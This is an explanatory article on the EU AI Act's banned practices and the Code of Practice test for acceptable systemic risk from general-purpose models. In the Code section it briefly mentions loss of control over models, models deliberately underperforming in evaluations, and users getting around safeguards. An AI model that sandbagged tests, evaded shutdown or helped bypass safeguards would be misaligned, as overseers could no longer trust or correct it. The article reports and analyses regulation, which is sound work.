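# The EU AI Act's banned practices and its "acceptable" systemic risk standard for general-purpose AI

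## How the AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Article 5 bans certain practices outright. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 applies that duty through a test in which the developer itself decides whether a risk is acceptable.

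The rules for AI systems and general-purpose models differ partly because they entered the law at different times. The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by level of risk, with an "unacceptable" tier at the top. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. As a result, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

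### Systems and models

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different systems. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models. ChatGPT, the application through which people use them, is a system, and so is a recruitment tool that another firm builds on the same model. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work.

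Article 5 applies to AI systems because the practices it bans are uses of a finished application, such as scoring citizens or reading employees' emotions, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose to forbid. Lawmakers kept this distinction when they added a ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The ban applies when a provider puts a system on the market, or someone uses one, for the banned purpose or without adequate safeguards.

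Article 55 places the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk on the model's provider, because the provider can inspect and retrain the model, while most firms that build on it cannot. A dangerous capability in the model passes into every system those firms build.

The same company often provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. A developer that builds its own model into its own product has generally placed the model on the market too. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that are used only for internal processes and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

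### Risk and systemic risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but it does not specify how to combine them. Multiplying the two makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death. Someone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight would consider the first a much greater risk, and the definition allows either view.

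Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and pass it on. A model's ability to help novices make a pathogen would plausibly qualify, but a fault in one hospital's diagnostic software would not, however grave the fault.

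Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider may contest the classification by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

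The threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to change it has been building. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, though observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus then made more than forty amendments to the Act but left Article 51, and so the 10^25 figure,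 unchanged. The Commission can still change the figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

### What Article 55 requires

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation. For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four more:

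- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
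- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The rest of the regime depends on the second duty, but its wording is open. Providers must evaluate their models according to the state of the art, and their security must be "adequate", which is at least a loose standard. Article 55 has no comparable standard for risk mitigation. It sets no level to which a provider must reduce a risk, and it does not forbid the release of a model whose risks remain high. On a literal reading, a provider that cuts a risk by a tenth has mitigated it. A court would very likely expect more, given the Act's aim of a high level of protection, but it would have to find the standard outside the text of Article 55.

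### The legal status of the Code

The Code of Practice is the main attempt to supply that measure. Its Safety and Security chapter explains how a provider of a systemic-risk model can comply with Article 55, including how it should determine whether the risks are acceptable. Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

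A harmonised standard gives providers more legal protection than a code of practice. A provider that follows a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Codes of practice do not grant this presumption and have "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus. A signatory can cite its adherence to a code as evidence of compliance, and probably as good evidence, but the Commission can still find that it has infringed Article 55. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models and was directing providers to the Code instead.

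The 2026 amendment also changed how a code of practice gains official recognition under Article 56. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through a formal implementing act. The legislators removed that power because they considered it unnecessary for a document with so little legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of national representatives, and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", but the amendment's preamble indicates that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is sufficient.

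A provider that does not sign has the same four duties. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It can choose its own method, but it has to build its case from the beginning instead of relying on a method the Commission has already examined.

### Proportionality

When a legal text is open to interpretation, EU lawyers turn to general principles, and proportionality comes up most often in arguments about the Act. It requires a measure to be suitable for achieving its aim and to go no further than necessary. The principle primarily constrains public authorities, so a law or a regulator's order that burdens people more than its purpose requires can be challenged in court.

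The ban on non-consensual intimate images, for example, restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, both of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, legislators defend the ban as proportionate because it protects the rights of others and is closely tailored. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and where a system has a legitimate purpose, the provider needs only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Even an outright ban must therefore pass a proportionality test when lawmakers draft it. Whether anyone may weigh benefits and drawbacks again when applying a ban to a particular case depends on the wording of each prohibition.

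Proportionality also guides interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses both proportionality and *effet utile* to work out what the Code requires of a provider's internal organisation. *Effet utile* is the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The two principles can favour different readings. *Effet utile* favours the reading of "mitigate" that actually protects the public, while proportionality favours the least burdensome reading that still does so. Neither provides a numerical limit on how much risk may remain.

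### Enforcement

The two regimes differ as sharply in their timetables and penalties as in their wording. The table compares them, and in both columns the maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two amounts.

| | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who places a banned AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, as the particular ban specifies | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
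| Who enforces | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Start date | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added in 2026 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported the upper ceiling on fines, the highest in the Act, a year before enforcement against model providers began. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the lower one. Under both ceilings, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for the largest developers. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems to December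 2027 and August 2028 but, as the National Law Review pointed out, did not delay the rules on general-purpose models.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. However, under Article 75, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive charge of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If a model developer's own chatbot broke Article 5, the case would normally go to the AI Office, but a case against an unrelated start-up that built a similar chatbot on the same model would normally go to a national authority.

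For models, the AI Office has had the following powers since 2 August 2026:

- **Article 91:** to demand documentation and information from the provider.
- **Article 92:** to evaluate the model itself, and to obtain access to it for that purpose.
- **Article 93:** to request that the provider take compliance measures, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** to fine the provider, within the ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

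A provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The powers over systems go further in some respects. For systems the AI Office supervises, the Digital Omnibus lets the Office's officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalty payments until a company complies.

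The wording of Article 93 affects how much the AI Office can do about a provider's judgement of risk. In the European Commission's *Article 93*, the power to request ordinary compliance measures refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Office can request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level. To request a restriction or recall, it need only meet the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Before requesting any measure, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider.

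## What Article 5 bans and how absolute the bans are

A practice that fits a description in Article 5 is illegal, in principle regardless of its benefits or how carefully it is carried out. In practice, the descriptions leave plenty of room for judgement. The scope of several bans depends on words such as "significant", "disproportionate" and "adequate", and only one or two bans have no such qualification.

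The 2024 text had eight bans, and the Digital Omnibus added two. The main guide to the original eight is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means. *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Commission wants authorities to read the bans broadly so that companies cannot design systems to avoid them. Still, applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

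| Article 5(1) | Banned practice | What limits the ban |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people | Behaviour must be materially distorted, with significant harm at least reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Much the same conditions as (a) |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images of people without their consent | For providers, a purpose test or a safeguards test |
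| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | The same tests, and a narrow defence under national law |
| (c) | Social scoring | Treatment must be out of context, unjustified or disproportionate |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases | No harm threshold and no exception |
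| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exception for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for the police |
| (h) | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Exceptions for listed purposes, with prior authorisation |

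### Conditions, balancing tests and exceptions

The ban on manipulation has the most conditions. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. If a shopping assistant invents a countdown to hurry a customer into buying a kettle, the trick is deceptive and may well work, but an unwanted kettle is not significant harm, so the case falls under consumer law. If the same trick pushes people in debt towards ruinous loans, Article 5 probably applies. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, because it covers techniques that have that effect as well as those with that objective.

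Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour. It would cover a city that ranked applicants for social housing by their library fines, however mild the disadvantage, because the contexts are unrelated. A tenant-scoring service that shut people out for years over one late rent payment is a harder case. The data and the treatment belong to the same context, so an authority would have to judge whether the treatment is proportionate to the person's behaviour. The word "unjustified" also gives the operator some room to argue that the score serves a legitimate purpose.

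The main limit on the ban on crime prediction is the word "solely". Police may not rate someone's risk of offending from a personality profile alone, but they may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Private companies have more freedom. The ban does not cover a firm that profiles customers to protect its own business without trying to predict a specific offence, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

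The ban on emotion recognition requires no proof of harm, but it covers only workplaces and education. The Commission reads its exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly, so an employer cannot use the exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Article 5 bars a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'.

The 2026 bans on intimate images and child abuse material come closest to ordinary risk regulation. Under the European Union's amendment, a provider breaks them if generating the material is the system's intended purpose, regardless of its safeguards. A provider also breaks them if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct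 misuse. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the bans therefore also apply to general image generators and chatbots. She writes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, but users can get around the blocks. The amendment gives no failure rate at which a safeguard stops being reliable. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may partly settle this.

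These bans mostly do not cover the people who make the images. The amendment prohibits use only by a deployer who acts for the banned purpose, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate may well commit a crime under national law, but Article 5 applies to whoever supplied the app.

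### An untargeted face-scraping tool

If a company crawled social networks, collected every photograph with a face in it, and converted the faces into templates that customers could search, an authority applying Article 5(1)(e) would check four things.

1. **Scraping by an AI system.** Scraping means extracting content automatically from multiple sources, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The crawler does this, and the software that finds and encodes the faces is an AI system.
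2. **No target.** Scraping is untargeted if it takes in as much as possible without focusing on a given individual or group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Searching the web for pictures of one named suspect is targeted. A company cannot escape by mixing targeted and untargeted searches that add up to a general database.
3. **The source.** The images must come from the internet or CCTV footage. It does not matter that people posted the photographs themselves.
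4. **A facial recognition database.** Any collection organised for rapid search by computer counts, even a temporary one, and facial recognition need not be its only purpose.

The company meets all four conditions, so the ban applies regardless of whether anyone came to harm, whether the tool has helped to find missing children, or how well the company protects its data. Of the ten bans, this one best fits the popular idea of a red line.

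The ban on scraping faces to build facial recognition databases does not stop a developer from scraping millions of faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, since the model does not identify anyone. It also covers only systems that "create or expand" a database, so a customer who searches a finished one is arguably outside it. Data protection law covers much of this gap. In 2024, before Article 5 applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built such a database, €30.5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

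### Police use of live facial recognition

The ban on live identification is general, but it comes with a detailed procedure for lifting it. Police might seek to use that procedure to scan the faces of people entering a railway station for a murder suspect.

1. **National law.** The country must have passed a law that allows such use. Without one, the ban is complete. A country may also set stricter rules than the Act's.
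2. **A listed purpose.** *Article 5* allows three: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and finding suspects in serious crimes. For suspects, the offence must appear in the Act's Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Murder qualifies. Shoplifting does not.
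3. **Necessity and balance.** The use must be "strictly necessary" for that purpose. Police must weigh the harm that would follow if they did not use the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned, which includes every commuter whose face the cameras scan.
4. **Preparation.** The force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.
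5. **Prior authorisation.** A court or an independent authority must approve each use on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications, and confine it to a strictly necessary time, place and group of people. In an urgent case police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
6. **During and after use.** The system may serve only to confirm the identity of the person sought, and no one may take a decision with adverse legal effects on its output alone. Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

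This looks more like a licensing scheme than a ban, and step 3 requires weighing benefits against harms, which a ban is supposed to rule out. But someone other than the user makes the final decision.

Article 5(1)(h) covers only the use of live identification systems, so companies may still develop and sell them under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It does not cover private security firms, or police who run recorded footage through facial recognition afterwards, though other rules apply to them. The distinction between live and recorded footage mattered in 2025, when Hungary extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Civil-liberties groups argued that this breached Article 5. A minor offence could never justify live use under step 2, so the dispute depended largely on whether the Hungarian system counted as live.

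### Why ban a practice outright?

The moral argument is that some practices wrong people regardless of what they achieve. The Act's preamble describes the banned practices as abusive and contrary to EU values and Charter rights, including dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. On this view, helping to solve a hundred burglaries does not justify a face database that puts millions of people in a permanent police line-up without asking them. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) quotes a similar argument for the nudification ban from Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered the Omnibus through the Parliament. He said that victims had been left to seek a remedy once they found an image, and that the ban would stop the abuse "at source".

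Another argument for bans is that a company can read a fixed rule before it builds anything, and a regulator can apply the rule without first proving harm or arguing with a firm that knows far more about its own product. A ban can also cost companies little. Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the Omnibus, told Tech Policy Press that most providers already had measures against the images AI nudifiers make, so the cost to them would be minimal (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). This predictability argument is strong for face scraping but much weaker for manipulation, where a company must guess what an authority will consider significant harm, and the Commission needed well over a hundred pages to explain the original eight bans.

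The AI Act's treatment of risk can be compared to British industrial safety regulation, which requires employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions. The top region contains risks the regulator considers unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the middle region, an activity may continue once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The bottom region contains risks so small that they need little attention. Article 5 can be read as the AI Act's top region, with high-risk systems in the middle and most other software at the bottom.

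The comparison explains some features of Article 5 that look inconsistent. An activity can leave the British scheme's top region if the operator changes it enough, much as an image generator can escape the nudification ban by adding adequate safeguards. The exceptions for police resemble the British scheme's "exceptional reasons". But the British regulator sets its limits by the size of the risk, and its limit for workers is roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. Article 5 bans types of practice whatever the size of the risk, so a tiny face-scraping project is as illegal as a vast one.

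The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects to this in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that the Act calls itself risk-based, but its lawmakers fixed the categories in advance, on limited empirical evidence and without a real analysis of both risks and benefits. Such a list will tend to ban some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Nudification tools are an example of a dangerous use it missed. Fake nude images of Spanish schoolgirls had caused a scandal in 2023, but the 2024 Act did not ban the tools that make them. Lawmakers acted only after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated sexualised images of real people on a huge scale in early 2026. They then took about half a year to change the list, so it is at least less rigid than Ebers suggests.

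Ebers's objection mostly fails against the face-scraping ban, though, because someone who thinks the practice wrongs people in itself would consider a risk-benefit analysis irrelevant. The objection is stronger against the bans that depend on predicted harm, where evidence about the size of that harm ought to matter.

Civil society groups have the opposite complaint, that lawmakers gave far too much weight to benefits. When the Act passed, rights organisations criticised the police exceptions and the limits on the emotion-recognition ban, which does not cover policing and border control, where people are least able to refuse. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the moral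 case for the bans, since a practice that violates human dignity whatever its benefits also does so outside the EU. EDRi also considers the 2026 bans rushed, since Article 112 already set out a procedure for reviewing the list.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under them by early 2026. No authority appears to have issued a fine under them since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a first test of the Act in October, which concerned incidents at AI laboratories.

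One reason is that responsibility is divided. Ireland's plan, for example, splits enforcement of the bans among its central bank, workplace tribunal, media regulator and data protection authority. Austria had not named a competent authority by 2 December 2026, the day the nudification ban began to apply, according to a Green party statement in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026).

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries, according to Mantzarlis (2026), *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), and only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said the Austrian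 Green MEP Lena Schilling. One day is too short to judge a ban, but these are legally the easy cases, because a site that exists to create fake nude images of people fails the purpose test whatever safeguards it has. The difficulty is finding the operator and enforcing an order.

The Commission first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The announcement also says that individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, so the first ruling on Article 5 may come from a victim's lawsuit.

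### Dangerous capabilities

Article 5 does not ban AI models for having dangerous capabilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the bans cover general-purpose AI systems, and providers are expected not to release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way, but the guidelines do not extend the bans to the underlying models. The 2026 amendment comes closest, because it uses the word "capabilities". But it refers to the capabilities of a system, which matter only because they make one kind of image foreseeable, and the system is legal if it has adequate safeguards.

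The manipulation ban could apply to a chatbot that talks people into serious harm, because of how the chatbot behaves towards them. Article 5 does not ban a model merely because it could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid's control system. Instead, Article 55 requires the model's provider to assess and mitigate that risk.

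## How a provider determines whether systemic risk is acceptable

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but sets no level at which they may stop mitigating it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) provides a procedure for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory identifies the systemic risks a model poses, analyses them, applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and then proceeds or stops. It must complete the whole procedure at least once before the model goes on the market, and repeat it after material changes.

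The signatory writes its own criteria in its Framework. It must approve the Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

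- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious actors to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

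The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a fifth compulsory risk. The final text includes discrimination only as an example to consider, so a provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

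For each risk it identifies, the signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber scenario, a criminal group without specialist skills might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it. The scenarios guide the tests that follow.

### Estimating probability and severity

The signatory gathers general evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, and they must do this at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario. If criminals would connect the model to hacking tools and let it retry a failed attack, a test without tools or retries would underestimate the danger. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

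The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, a reference model that qualifies as safe, or the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A signatory that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference model, even if it has not passed the Code's own test. The signatory must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

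The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. A provider can therefore complete the procedure without putting a number on the chance of a catastrophe. This is defensible, since there is little data from which to calculate the frequency of AI-assisted pandemics, and a precise figure could be mostly guesswork. But without numbers, it is hard to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "moderate".

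### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory normally sets risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must:

- refer to the model's capabilities, though they may also include its tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics;
- be measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a provider worried about the concentration of economic power might find no capability test that measures it.

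The Framework must include a tier that the signatory's models have not yet reached, to serve as a warning line. Once a model passes the highest tier, the signatory has to define another. The Framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

Risk depends on more than a model's capability tier. The same hacking ability is much less dangerous in a model that only vetted security firms can use than in one that anybody can download. Measure 4.1 therefore requires the signatory to describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable. The signatory might accept a model at a certain tier only if particular safeguards are in place. It must also justify how this method "ensures" that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. Because each risk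 must pass separately, a signatory cannot offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk.

The Code never defines "acceptable". Its glossary circularly defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable. The definition of "appropriate" constrains signatories a little, because it requires measures to be suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Framework must also be state of the art. A company that set its cyber tier at the ability to disable every electricity grid in Europe would struggle to meet those requirements, but signatories have wide discretion between that extreme and a very cautious tier.

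### The safety margin

When it applies its criteria, the signatory must leave a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk may change.** The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for example.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may have failed to elicit the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have a poor record.
- **The safeguards may fail.** Users may find ways to circumvent or disable them.

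The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code does not specify its size. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was somewhat more demanding. It called for a "sufficiently wide" margin, and its detailed measures favoured numerical margins where possible.

In an invented example, a signatory sets a cyber tier at a 50% success rate on a fixed set of 200 hacking tasks. Under its Framework, a model below the tier may go on general release, while a model at or above it needs additional safeguards. Its new model solves 84 tasks, or 42%, so without a margin the company could release it.

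According to the company's records, however, outside testers have often elicited stronger performance from its models than its own staff did, typically by giving the models better tools. The company therefore adds 10 percentage points to the score to account for under-elicitation. The adjusted score is 42 + 10 = 52%, so the company must treat the model as having reached the tier and cannot proceed with the general release as planned.

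Suppose it then restricts the strongest hacking functions to vetted users and adds filters that block requests for attack code. These safeguards do not lower the model's underlying capability, so the adjusted score remains 52%. The company must show that its criteria allow a model at this tier with these safeguards, and that the safeguards withstand serious attempts to bypass them. If it shows both, it can release the model in this restricted form.

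With a margin of 5 points, the adjusted score would have been 47% and the original release could have gone ahead, so the choice of margin can matter as much as the choice of tier. Even a 10-point margin may be too small, because it covers only under-elicitation and not sampling error. If the 200 tasks behave like a random sample, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval is roughly 35% to 49%. The company would also need to consider later improvements to the model and the chance that its safeguards fail.

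### Proceeding or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing a model, making it available or using it if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore covers a model that a company uses internally before any release.

If the risks are not acceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must do three things before proceeding:

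1. Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.
2. Add safety or security measures.
3. Identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The rule makes no exception for commercial pressure or for a competitor that has released a similar model. In the third draft, signatories promised only that the comparison with their criteria would "inform the decision" on whether to proceed, although they also had to reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level.

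In another respect, the final text is looser than the third draft, which required a signatory that found a risk acceptable to consider whether the remaining risk warranted further mitigation. Commitment 4 no longer includes this step, so it has no counterpart to Britain's ALARP rule. A signatory whose risk is just within its own limit passes the Code's acceptance test, though Article 55 arguably still requires it to take an easy precaution that would reduce the risk further.

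### The justification to the AI Office

The signatory explains its decision in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires it to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company made the decision, and whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced it.

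In the invented example, the company would have to defend its 50% tier and its 10-point allowance. It might name the release of a much better hacking toolkit as a condition that would undermine its reasoning. Other parts of the report provide the evidence for checking such claims, including all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.

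The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer, but must send the Measure 7.2 justification without delay. The Code does not require the signatory to wait for a reply, so the Office might not see the justification for releasing a model until the day it is released.

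The signatory must also update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as a serious incident or a new way of using the model. For its most capable models, it must generally provide an update at least every six months.

### Whether benefits can count

The provider of a model that could help design both medicines and pathogens might argue that the lives the model could save justify a biological risk that would otherwise be too high. Later drafts of the Code left less room for this argument than earlier ones.

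The second draft used the phrase "taking into account both benefits and risks" in a box about adapting the commitments to small companies and to different ways of distributing models, not in the test for acceptable risk. The more relevant passages were Measure 5.3, which encouraged signatories to consider the potential benefits of deployment when justifying a release, and Measure 11.2, which encouraged them to consider any benefits that safeguards would sacrifice. Signatories still had to define an unacceptable tier for every risk and set conditions under which they would not proceed.

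The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* no longer mentions benefits in the corresponding measures. The drafters explained that they had focused the reasons for release on whether the mitigations were adequate, after feedback about how many factors can influence a release decision. They kept the unacceptable tier but required it only for a selected list of risks. They also dropped the aim of a fixed scale for comparing companies, because it conflicted with signatories' freedom to define tiers differently.

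| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tier | One at which the risk is unacceptable | The same, but only for selected risks | One that the model has not reached |
| Comparable scale | Where possible | Dropped | None |
| Decision | The Framework sets conditions for not proceeding | Comparison with the criteria informs the decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
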